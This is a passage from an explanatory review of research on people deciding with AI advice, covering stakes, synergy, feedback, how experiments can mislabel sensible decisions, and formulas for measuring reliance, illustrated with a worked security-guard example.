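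Critics often assume that people would be more careful if the decisions mattered. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested this with 52 online participants, who diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. The AI was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if they made too many mistakes. The other read that it was life-threatening, had £4.50 at stake and faced a stricter accuracy target.

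The group with more at stake took longer to decide with the AI but was no more accurate. It also accepted the AI's wrong diagnoses more often. Johnson suggests that people who could not verify their own judgement deferred to the AI under pressure. When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, the typical participant kept the right answer 33% of the time with high stakes and 42% with low stakes. This difference was the clearest sign of deference, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, and the experiment was small.

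Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found the opposite effect of stakes in much larger experiments totalling 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the AI they used nearly always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer. In one experiment with 843 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question.

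| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no money at stake | 28% | 11% |
| Correct answers, money at stake | 27% | 16% |
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% |

People with money at stake asked the AI for advice less often, and it lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points instead of 17. Here the stakes reduced the harm, but it was still large.

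The two studies differ in too many ways to say why their results conflict. For instance, Johnson's participants risked one bonus for the whole task, while those in the film experiment could win or lose money on every question. Neither a £4.50 bonus nor a 10-cent penalty is much like the prospect of harming a patient. But the conflict is a good reason not to dismiss a laboratory finding of excessive reliance by assuming that professionals with more to lose would take more care, since they might take more time and still follow the AI.

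### Different tasks and ways of working together

In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI provided input and a person made the final decision. Of the 370 results, 336 came from decision tasks, and participants never had another task to do at the same time. The negative average for synergy is therefore weak evidence about an office where the AI drafts a report and a person corrects it, or where each handles a different part of the work.

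Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists reviewed an AI's analysis of a patient and gave it feedback, which it used to produce an assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI chose which images to classify itself and which to pass to a person. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, lower than the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. The average effect across the three experiments was +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.87, so the effect could easily be due to chance.

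*AutoAnalysis* provides somewhat better evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation and synergy when people and generative AI divided the work. They treat this as a hypothesis to test in experiments, because studies in which the work was divided may differ in other ways too.

Conversation may matter as well. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with one of two AI models. People got 55.5% right alone. GPT-4o got 71% right alone, and people who worked with it did better than that. Llama-3.1-8B got only 39% right alone, yet working with it raised people's scores by an estimated 16 percentage points. People even improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

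Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. People with the AI did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. The two sets of data involve different people, questions and AI systems, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, predictions from experiments in which people cannot reply to the AI may not hold in a workplace that gives its staff a chatbot.

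The experiment by Bansal and colleagues also shows that a result can fail to hold even within the laboratory. On average, its teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. The usual statistical test checks whether new participants would probably do the same on the same questions. Riedl and Weidmann tested whether the result would also hold for new questions of the same kind. It did for two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of reviews, but not for logic questions from a law school admission test. Every workplace brings new cases, so a result that depends on a particular set of questions is of little use there. Researchers can reduce this problem with little extra effort by using more questions.

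### Feedback and practice

People who work with an AI for months may learn when to trust it, but participants in the experiments covered by the 2024 meta-analysis had little chance to. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 74 papers in that meta-analysis. The median number of trials was 30, and participants typically had a single session with no practice and were never told whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included any conditions with this kind of feedback.

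Berger and colleagues compared the results with and without feedback. They report 95% credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| Conditions | Results | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
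| AI explanations, feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The difference is largest where the AI explained its answers. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, because they need that feedback to learn which explanations to believe. They argue that researchers have underestimated human-AI teams by studying beginners who get no chance to learn.

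This is plausible, and it would reverse the direction of the effect, not just change its size. But the evidence is thin. The interval around +0.30 includes zero, and the interval for the difference between the two explanation conditions runs from 0 to 0.94. The comparison is also correlational, because none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The experiments with feedback may have had easier tasks or better-matched AI systems. Berger and colleagues checked the other factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and found that the direction of the difference stayed the same, but they agree that only new experiments can settle whether feedback is the cause.

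Only four of the ten papers with feedback also tested explanations, and one of the four is the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Riedl and Weidmann found an advantage in the data from that experiment, but it did not extend to new logic questions. Part of the evidence for synergy with feedback comes from this same data.

Feedback at work may also be worse than in these ten papers, nearly all of which provided it after every trial. A guard who turns away a genuine employee will hear about it within minutes, but one who admits an impostor may never find out. Hearing mainly about the first kind of mistake, the guard could reasonably conclude that the system raises too many false alarms and start ignoring it. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. An experiment without feedback may match jobs like this more closely.

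More time together does not guarantee improvement. When Berger and colleagues examined three sets of data trial by trial, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, but only if they had informative signals to learn from. In the spacecraft experiment by Qin and colleagues, three sessions together did not close the gap between the human-AI teams and the human teams. Of the 370 results in the meta-analysis, 332 came from single-session studies. Those 332 cannot show what happens after a year, when staff may know the system's weaknesses well or may have stopped checking its answers.

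### Could participants have known the best answer?

An experiment's conclusions may also be wrong about its own participants. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024; published in 2025 as *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*) that researchers often call decisions bad without having given people enough information to make good ones.

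In their imaginary experiment, participants decide whether to book flights. For each flight, they see some details and an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, and that they will lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or reject a punctual one. Nobody tells them how common delays are. The researchers find that people who see explanations follow wrong predictions more often, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

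Participants who do not know how often flights are delayed have to guess whether to follow a warning. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If 10 flights in 100 are delayed, it will correctly warn about 8 of them and wrongly warn about 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 warnings, or 31%, will be right, so the best response to a warning is to book anyway. If 50 flights in 100 are delayed, 40 of its 50 warnings will be right, and the best response is not to book. The AI in the example also displays its confidence, but this does not solve the problem because participants do not learn exactly what probability the figure represents.

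The best answer also depends on what each outcome is worth. In another version, booking a flight earns 50 cents if it is on time and costs a dollar if it is delayed, while rejecting it costs 50 cents if it is on time and earns 80 cents if it is delayed. If *q* is the chance of a delay, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5*q* on average and rejecting is worth −0.5 + 1.3*q*. Booking is better only if *q* is below about 36%. With a 40% chance of delay, a participant should reject the flight under these payments but book it when both mistakes cost 50 cents. If researchers don't judge decisions by the same rule they use to pay participants, they may count sensible decisions as errors.

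Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions. Their test applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten (26%) gave participants enough information to work out the best response in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. A common fault was to tell participants the AI had one accuracy but show them cases on which its accuracy was different, as Cabrera and colleagues did with their hotel reviews.

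This objection does not undermine the synergy figure of −0.23, which is a comparison of scores. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-randomised experiment can show that an AI raised or lowered people's scores, even if the participants lacked information. But the figure does not show that people are poor judges of when to trust an AI, since many participants may have been solving a different problem from the one the researchers scored.

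A test-bed result may not hold at work because employees have knowledge that participants lacked. Experienced guards know that impostors are rare, so they would be right to doubt most alarms at the door. The same habit would look like a failure in an experiment where half of the faces are impostors and participants aren't told so. Hullman and colleagues argue that withholding such information can't be defended as realistic, even though employers don't give exact probabilities either, because participants' guesses about an unclear task are no substitute for the goals and experience people bring to their jobs.

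They describe any extrapolation from an experiment to the real world as "a leap of faith". That seems too strong, given how often occupational psychology has extrapolated successfully. Their remedy of telling participants exactly how common impostors are makes the participants' decisions easier to judge, but it does not make them behave more like guards who have had to learn this from experience.

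### When the AI improves

Of the seven differences, the AI system changes fastest. Munger calls the general problem temporal validity, and *Knowledge Decays* examines how far findings from one time can serve as knowledge at another. Many of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were simple statistical models, and some experiments had no working AI. Synergy was −0.59 with the simple models and −0.02 with deep learning, the more powerful technique behind modern AI.

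Average synergy also seemed to be improving each year, from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to −0.47 in 2021, +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in the first half of 2023. *AutoAnalysis* suggests that, despite this trend, human-AI teams still do not routinely outperform both the human alone and the AI alone. For generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues put augmentation at +0.53 (confidence interval +0.45 to +0.61) and synergy at −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone.

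A better AI can help people more and still make synergy harder to achieve. In the earlier example, the guard was right on 70 faces out of 100 and the system on 80. Suppose a new version of the system is right on 95, and the guard is still right on 70. They might disagree on 29 faces, and the guard would be right on only two of those.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | 80 | 95 |
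| Faces on which they disagree | 30 | 29 |
| Guard is right | 10 | 2 |
| System is right | 20 | 27 |
| Gain for a guard who always follows the system | +10 | +25 |
| Highest possible team score | 90 | 97 |

A guard who could tell good advice from bad had ten errors to correct with the old system but has only two with the new one. Those two are mixed in with 27 cases in which the system is right and the guard is wrong. Overruling the system correctly twice and incorrectly three times would leave the team below 95. But always following it now adds 25 points to the guard's score instead of 10.

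An improvement in the AI is therefore likely to increase augmentation and may reverse the direction of synergy. The +0.46 for tasks on which people were better alone is especially likely to become outdated, because it applies only while people remain better. AI must have overtaken people on some of those tasks since 2023. Before relying on a 2021 experiment in which experts improved on an AI, an employer would need to know whether the experts would still beat the current system.

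The results for conversation are a partial exception. GPT-4o did better than people working alone, but people working with GPT-4o did better still. However, GPT-4o left 29% of the questions unanswered or wrong. If a newer model got nearly all of them right, people could add almost nothing on the same test, though they might still contribute on harder problems.

A referee of the 2024 meta-analysis expected this trend, arguing in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* that teams would rarely beat the AI's average score as the technology improved, especially since researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well. But the referee did not think this would make people unnecessary, because organisations keep them involved mainly to catch rare and serious errors, which hardly affect an average score.

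Suppose the two errors of the new face-recognition system that the guard can correct both involve admitting an intruder, while the 27 faces the guard gets wrong all belong to employees. A guard who ignores the system stops both intruders and delays 27 employees, which lowers the score from 95 to 70. If admitting an intruder does 100 times as much harm as delaying an employee, the guard has prevented 200 units of harm and caused 27. An experiment that measured accuracy would find that the guard made things much worse, even though the guard reduced the total harm.

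## How is the influence of AI advice on one person's decision measured?

Most measures of an AI's influence compare what a person decided before and after seeing its advice. Researchers have devised many formulas for this comparison, and different formulas can rank the same two people in opposite orders.

In the earlier example of the guard and the face-recognition system, both are right on 60 of the 100 faces, only the system on 20, only the guard on 10, and neither on 10. Suppose two teams, X and Y, each consist of such a guard and this system. The guard answers first, sees the system's answer, and may then change their own.

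| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the system where only the system is right (20 faces) | 18 | 11 |
| Follows the system where only the guard is right (10 faces) | 8 | 1 |
| Final score | 80 | 80 |

The guard in Team X almost always defers to the system when they disagree. The guard in Team Y is hard to persuade, but he hardly ever gives up a right answer because of the system's advice. Each team scores ten points higher than its guard alone and the same as the system alone, so an employer couldn't tell the guards apart from the scores.

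The example assumes that a guard never changes an answer the system agrees with. A pre-study in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) supports this assumption, since none of its ten students changed a yes-or-no answer that matched the advice. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore showed advice only when it contradicted the participant's answer. This saved time, but participants learned that any advice meant disagreement, which is not how most real systems work.

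### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure needs only the final decision and the advice:

Agreement fraction = final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions

Team X ends up agreeing with the system on 96 faces and Team Y on 82. A stricter measure leaves out the 70 faces on which each guard agreed with it from the start:

Switch fraction = decisions changed to match the advice ÷ decisions where the person first disagreed with it

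The guards disagreed with the system on 30 faces. Team X switched on 26 of them (87%) and Team Y on 12 (40%).

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, divide the same changes by all the advice given, which gives 26% and 12%. They call this "deference strength" and treat it as another name for the switch fraction, although the denominators differ. The 87% is the share of disagreements in which the guard switches to the system's answer, while the 26% is the share of decisions at the door that the system changes. If the system seldom disagreed with the guard, the second figure would be small even for a guard who always switched.

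They also propose an "influence index", which is the agreement between the AI and the person's final decisions minus the agreement between the AI and the person's first decisions. With plain percentages, Team X would get 96 − 70 = 26 points and Team Y 12. Their version instead measures agreement with inter-rater reliability, a statistic for how closely two judges agree. Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but the highest influence index was only 0.27, for reading X-rays. Presumably the clinicians and the AI had often agreed to begin with.

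These figures do not depend on whether the advice was good. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly.

| Participants who… | Agreement | Switching | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underestimated their score | 70% | 50% | 72% |
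| Estimated it correctly | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| Overestimated it | 59% | 32% | 45% |

The first two groups agreed and switched about equally often, but their accuracy differed by 11 percentage points. Part of that gap comes from how the groups were formed, since people who score highly have more room to underestimate. Even so, a reader could not detect the difference from the agreement and switching columns alone.

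One remedy is to check the answers in disputed cases:

Accuracy after initial disagreement = correct final decisions in those cases ÷ decisions where the person first disagreed with the advice

This removes the easy cases that everyone gets right, but it does not distinguish between the two guards. Team X gets 18 + 2 = 20 of the 30 disputed faces right and Team Y gets 11 + 9 = 20, so both are 67% accurate.

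### Advice in the form of a number

A guard can only accept or reject a verdict, but someone estimating the price of a house can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A participant started at $300,000, saw a prediction of $360,000 and settled on $345,000. They moved $45,000 out of a possible $60,000, which is a weight of 0.75. The weight would be 0 if they had ignored the advice and 1 if they had adopted it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that, of the common measures of reliance, only this one extends to answers on a continuous scale. With yes-or-no answers, each disagreement has a weight of either 0 or 1, and the average weight is the switch fraction.

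The formula becomes erratic when the first estimate is close to the advice. If the AI had predicted $301,000 and the participant had settled on $310,000, the weight would be 10. If it had predicted exactly $300,000, the weight would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero. Some versions, including the one Campagner and colleagues print, also ignore minus signs. In those versions, a participant who responded to the $360,000 prediction by lowering their estimate to $255,000 would also get 0.75.

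The weight of advice depends on how far apart the person and the AI started. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews research in which people often discounted advice more when it was far from their first judgement, although clinicians in one study moved towards an algorithm's estimates despite strong disagreement. A researcher comparing two AI systems could therefore find different weights just because one system's estimates tend to be further from the participants' own.

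The weight of advice is also calculated without using the right answer. If the house sold for $310,000, the participant's revision increased the error from $10,000 to $35,000.

### Eight combinations and three sets of labels

To judge whether a change was for the better, a researcher needs to know whether the first decision, the advice and the final decision were each right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) sets out how three schools of thought label them. The last two columns count the faces in the example.

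| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 2 | 9 |
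| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 8 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 2 | 9 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
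| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance | 60 | 60 |

The traditional view ignores the first decision. A person who ends up with the AI's wrong answer over-relies, and one who ends up without its right answer under-relies:

Over-reliance = wrong advice that the final decision matches ÷ all wrong advice

Under-reliance = right advice that the final decision does not match ÷ all right advice

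The system was wrong on 20 faces, and Team X's final answer matched it on 18 of them, an over-reliance of 90%. But on 10 of those 18, the guard had already given the same wrong answer without help, so the guard switched to the system's wrong answer on only eight. Over-reliance overstates the system's influence even more for Team Y, where it is 55% (11 of 20) although the guard switched to a wrong answer only once.

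Traditional "appropriate reliance" has a different problem. The label covers every row in which the final decision is right, so the share of appropriate reliance equals accuracy, which is 80% for both teams. This can happen even when a study records a first decision. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) recorded one in an experiment where people judged whether a machine translation was good enough to share. But it counted reliance as appropriate whenever a participant corrected a wrong decision or kept a right one, which again includes every right final decision.

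The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They argue that a mistake caused by AI advice differs ethically, in a major way, from one the person would have made anyway. Their view therefore covers only the four rows in which the first decision and the advice differ in correctness. If the first decision, the advice and the final decision are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If the person rejects an answer that they and the AI had both given, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word.

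Leaving out the agreed cases misses some influence, because an AI can influence someone by agreeing with them. *Under what influence* defines influence to include making a person more or less confident. On the ten faces where the guard and the system are both wrong, an uncertain guard working alone might have asked a colleague to look, but may not bother once the system has given the same answer. The recorded decision is the same before and after the advice, so a measure based on switching doesn't detect this effect.

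Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) developed the dominance view in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. It concerns how far a technology takes over a person's decision, for better or worse. It has a label for all eight rows, but the labels can confuse people who know the other views. When the system corrects a guard's mistake, this is "appropriate reliance" in the traditional view and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view, where "over-reliance" means only that the guard gave up his own answer for the system's.

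### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues turned their four rows into two rates, one for right advice and one for wrong advice:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions that met right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first decisions kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions that met wrong advice

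| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 | 11 ÷ 20 = 0.55 |
| RSR | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20 | 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90 |

These rates show that the guard in Team X accepts good and bad advice alike, while the guard in Team Y resists bad advice well but also rejects nearly half of the good advice.

The teams' scores are equal because the system is right in twice as many disagreements as the guard. Schemmer and colleagues show that a team beats the AI alone only if

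RSR × cases where only the person is right > (1 − RAIR) × cases where only the AI is right

The left side is what the person saves by overruling the AI, and the right side is what the person loses. Team X saves 0.20 × 10 = 2 faces and loses 0.10 × 20 = 2. Team Y saves nine and loses nine, so both teams perform exactly as well as the system.

The same two guards would not tie if the system were weaker. Suppose only the guard is right on 20 faces and only the system on 10, so that the guard alone scores 80 and the system alone 70. If RAIR and RSR stayed the same, Team X would score 73, which is worse than the guard alone, while Team Y would achieve synergy with a score of about 84. An employer therefore cannot use RAIR and RSR to choose between the guards without also knowing how often the guard and the system are each right when they disagree.

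The two rates have to be interpreted together. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw the words that most influenced it.

| | RAIR | RSR | Followed right advice after a wrong first answer | Followed wrong advice after a right first answer |
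|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 30% | 72% | 30% | 28% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 39% | 69% | 39% | 31% |

The last two columns show that people who saw only the verdict changed their answers to match right and wrong advice at almost the same rate, as they would have if they had decided at random. This suggests that their RSR of 72% was high because they seldom changed their minds. The researchers instead took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. With the highlighted words, the gap between the columns grew from two points to eight, so the explanations may have helped people tell good advice from bad. The rise in RAIR was only just statistically significant.

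*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies the same two rates to advice from language models, combines them into a single number:

Appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR)

A ratio of 1 means that the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. The ratio is about 1.05 for Schemmer's participants who saw only the verdict, 1.1 for Team X and 5.5 for Team Y. It is useful for checking whether someone follows advice at random, but it is a poor guide to performance. A guard who followed all the right advice and 4 of the 10 pieces of wrong advice would have a ratio of 2.5, less than half of Team Y's, but would score 86. For a guard who never followed wrong advice, the ratio would be undefined because its denominator, 1 − RSR, would be zero.

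The dominance view has its own pair of numbers, which compare odds. For automation bias, the tendency to give up a right answer for a machine's wrong one, Casolin and colleagues give the formula as

Automation bias = [*a* ÷ (*N* − *a*)] ÷ [*b* ÷ (*N* − *b*)]

where *a* is the number of right decisions abandoned after wrong advice, *b* is the number kept, and *N* is the number of cases. Team X has (8 ÷ 92) ÷ (2 ÷ 98) = 4.3 and Team Y has 0.1. Values above 1 mean that wrong advice usually wins. The companion measure compares right advice rejected with right advice accepted, and gives 0.09 for Team X and 0.80 for Team Y. Campagner and colleagues, who call it self-anchoring bias, found a value of 6.9 among clinicians reading MRI scans. These clinicians kept a wrong first reading far more often than they let the AI correct it.

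Counting every case in *N* makes the odds ratios somewhat arbitrary. If the experiment had included only the 30 disputed faces, Team X's automation bias would have been 5.1 instead of 4.3, even if the guard had behaved the same way.

The choice of denominator matters even more for "over-reliance". Team X's over-reliance is 90% by the traditional formula. It is 80% under the appropriateness view, which divides the eight harmful changes by the ten correct first decisions that were followed by wrong advice. *Should I Share this Translation?* counts changes from right to wrong as a proportion of cases, which gives 8% if all 100 faces are included.

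### How much advice, and which advice?

A guard can follow the system too often or too rarely, or follow it on the wrong faces. RAIR and RSR mix these errors together, but *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates them and measures how much each one reduces performance.

They were responding to a contradiction in the traditional view. The guard who follows the system in 60% of disagreements, at random, matches the system's wrong answer on 16 faces and rejects its right answer on eight, so over-reliance looks like the main fault. Yet always following the system would have raised the guard's score from 76 to 80, which suggests that the guard relied on it too little.

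Guo and colleagues start with the reliance level, the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when the two disagree. In the example, the reliance level is the switch fraction, which is 87% for Team X and 40% for Team Y. They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and must choose between them.

The baseline is the best score this decision-maker could get by backing the same party every time, which is 80, from always following the system. The benchmark is the highest score possible when choosing case by case, which is 90, because both are wrong on ten faces. Reaching it means following the system on 20 of the 30 disputed faces, or 67%. By this standard, Team X over-relies on the system and Team Y under-relies on it. Combining the two could add at most ten points to the baseline.

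Next, the rational decision-maker must follow the system exactly as often as the real guard did, but on the best possible faces. At Team X's level, the decision-maker follows the system on 26 faces, including all 20 where the system is right and six where it is wrong, for a score of 60 + 20 + 4 = 84. At Team Y's level, the decision-maker can follow the system on only 12 faces. The system is right on all 12, but the decision-maker has to reject its right answer on the other eight, for a score of 60 + 12 + 10 = 82.

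Subtracting this restricted score from the benchmark gives the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. Subtracting the actual score from the restricted score gives the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the ten points available.

| | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90 | 90 |
| Best score at the guard's own reliance level | 84 | 82 |
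| Actual score | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 6 points (0.6) | 8 points (0.8) |
| Discrimination loss | 4 points (0.4) | 2 points (0.2) |

Team Y's guard is good at picking which advice to take, but he loses most of the available points by taking too little of it. Telling him how accurate the system is might be enough to correct this. Team X's guard would gain from following the system a little less, but only if he also learned where it goes wrong. If he followed it on 26 disputed faces chosen at random, he would score about 79 on average, so his own choices gained him only about one point. Team Y's guard would score 74 if he chose at random, so his own choices gained him six points.

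This analysis depends on the accuracy of its benchmark. A score of 90 is possible only if something about each disputed face reveals who is right. Suppose the only clue is whether the photograph is blurred. Of the 30 disputed faces, 12 are blurred, and the guard is right on eight of those. The other 18 are sharp, and the system is right on 16. The best rule is then to trust the guard on blurred photographs and the system on sharp ones, which scores 60 + 8 + 16 = 84, so six of the ten points were never attainable. To address this problem, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound, which assumes that every case fully reveals who is right, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases together.

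The framework has already changed the interpretation of some older experiments. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI in their experiment with law school admission questions. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so urging people to trust the AI less would have achieved little. In an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so no group could have shown much synergy, whatever explanations it received.

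Campagner and colleagues object that Guo's definition of appropriate reliance covers accepting right advice but not rejecting wrong advice. This objection seems mistaken, because the rational decision-maker in Guo's framework does both, and a guard who accepts wrong advice loses points. The framework can also weight mistakes differently, so that admitting an intruder counts 100 times as much as delaying an employee, whereas RAIR and RSR weight both mistakes equally.

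### What the measures assume

All of these measures except the agreement fraction and the traditional formulas require a first judgement, which people do not always have. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, many people declined to answer without the AI, and hardly any declined with it. RAIR and RSR do not capture this influence, because "I don't know" is neither a right nor a wrong first decision.

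Some of the rates are also based on very few cases. In each set of six questions in *Knowing About Knowing*, the AI was wrong on only two. A participant's RSR for that set therefore depended on two questions at most, and on none if the participant's first answers to both were wrong. Researchers need to include enough wrong advice, but this makes a normally accurate AI less realistic.

The eight combinations work best with yes-or-no questions. The questions in that experiment had four possible answers, so a participant and the AI could both be wrong and still disagree. Someone who switched from one wrong answer to another would raise the switch fraction but leave RAIR and RSR unchanged. The combinations suit advice from generative AI even less well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that such advice often has no fixed right answer and that people do not simply accept or reject it.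 For example, there is no obvious way to calculate a switch fraction for a manager who keeps two sentences of a drafted letter and rewrites the rest.

Over-reliance, under-reliance, accuracy after disagreement, RAIR, RSR and Guo's losses can be measured only when the right answer is known, and in workplaces it often isn't. Agreement, switching and the weight of advice are easier to use there because they don't require a right answer.

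An AI may also be useful without influencing the decision. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of clinical AI miss other kinds of value by concentrating on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the task the AI was trained for. If the system let a guard make the same 100 decisions in half the time, the switch fraction would be zero, even though the employer might value the time saved.

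### Does asking for a first judgement change the result?

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may cling to their first answers under their method, as in the house-price experiment. They cite work by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that deciding alone first can reduce over-reliance. If so, the method reduces the over-reliance it is used to measure. Schemmer and colleagues think deciding alone first may also help explain why their participants accepted so little correct advice.

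*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI summaries of customer reviews. People agreed with the summary more when they saw it before the reviews. When they read the reviews first, the summary often led to no revision. The order may matter for more than one reason, because people who saw the summary second had already read the evidence it was based on.

The timing of AI advice does not always make a clear difference. Fogliato and colleagues asked online participants to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment with the question, while others made a prediction first and revised it after seeing the assessment. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups in accuracy or in the kinds of error people made. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the baselines and benchmarks differed between the groups, so similar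 scores may not mean that both groups used the information they had equally well.

Making a first judgement probably reduces the AI's influence, by an amount that depends on the task. The switch fraction from an experiment is therefore probably a low estimate of that influence in a workplace that will not ask for a first judgement. If the employer plans to make guards commit to an answer before they see the system's, the experiment matches the job.

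Researchers can also measure influence without asking for a first judgement. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on the decisions of people who worked alone and using it to predict what each participant would have decided without advice. A simpler option is to have one group of guards work alone and show another group the system's answers from the start. Researchers then compare the two groups' decisions, separately for the faces the system gets right and those it gets wrong. If the guards in the example behaved the same way under this design, the results would be as follows.

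| | Guards alone | Team X | Team Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the system is right (80 faces) | 75% | 98% | 89% |
| Right answers where the system is wrong (20 faces) | 50% | 10% | 45% |

The table shows nearly everything that RAIR and RSR do. Right advice helps Team X more, and wrong advice harms it far more. The ten faces on which both are wrong no longer distort the results, because the guards working alone get those wrong too. But if the system's wrong answer misled some guards and prompted others to look again and correct themselves, the two effects would partly cancel out.

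Researchers could also add a third group, whose members answer first and then see the advice, to measure how asking for a first judgement affects the final decision. Apart from chance, any difference between this group's final decisions and those of the group that saw the advice from the start would be due to that first judgement.

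## How can influence be measured when a group and an AI decide together?

Measures such as the switch fraction, RAIR and RSR compare one person's answer before and after one piece of advice. A group discussion rarely has such a clear before and after, because people may change their minds several times, often in response to each other, and the AI can also speak many times.

The AI's statements also depend on what people have said. If one member keeps praising a job candidate and the AI's summary repeats the praise, the AI may only be passing on that member's influence. An AI that plays devil's advocate argues against whatever the group seems to favour, so it may support one candidate in the third minute and another in the eighth. There is then no single piece of advice to compare with the decision. And if the AI draws up the shortlist, everyone can choose from it without disagreeing with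 the AI, which leaves the switch fraction undefined.

### One hiring decision, counted in different ways

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara must choose between two candidates, P and Q. Before they meet, Ana and Ben prefer P, while Cara prefers Q. During the discussion, an AI argues for Q and persuades Ana. Ben ignores the AI but changes his mind when Ana repeats its argument. All three vote for Q.

| Method | What it counts | Result |
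|---|---|---|
| Final agreement | Votes that match the AI's choice | 3 of 3 |
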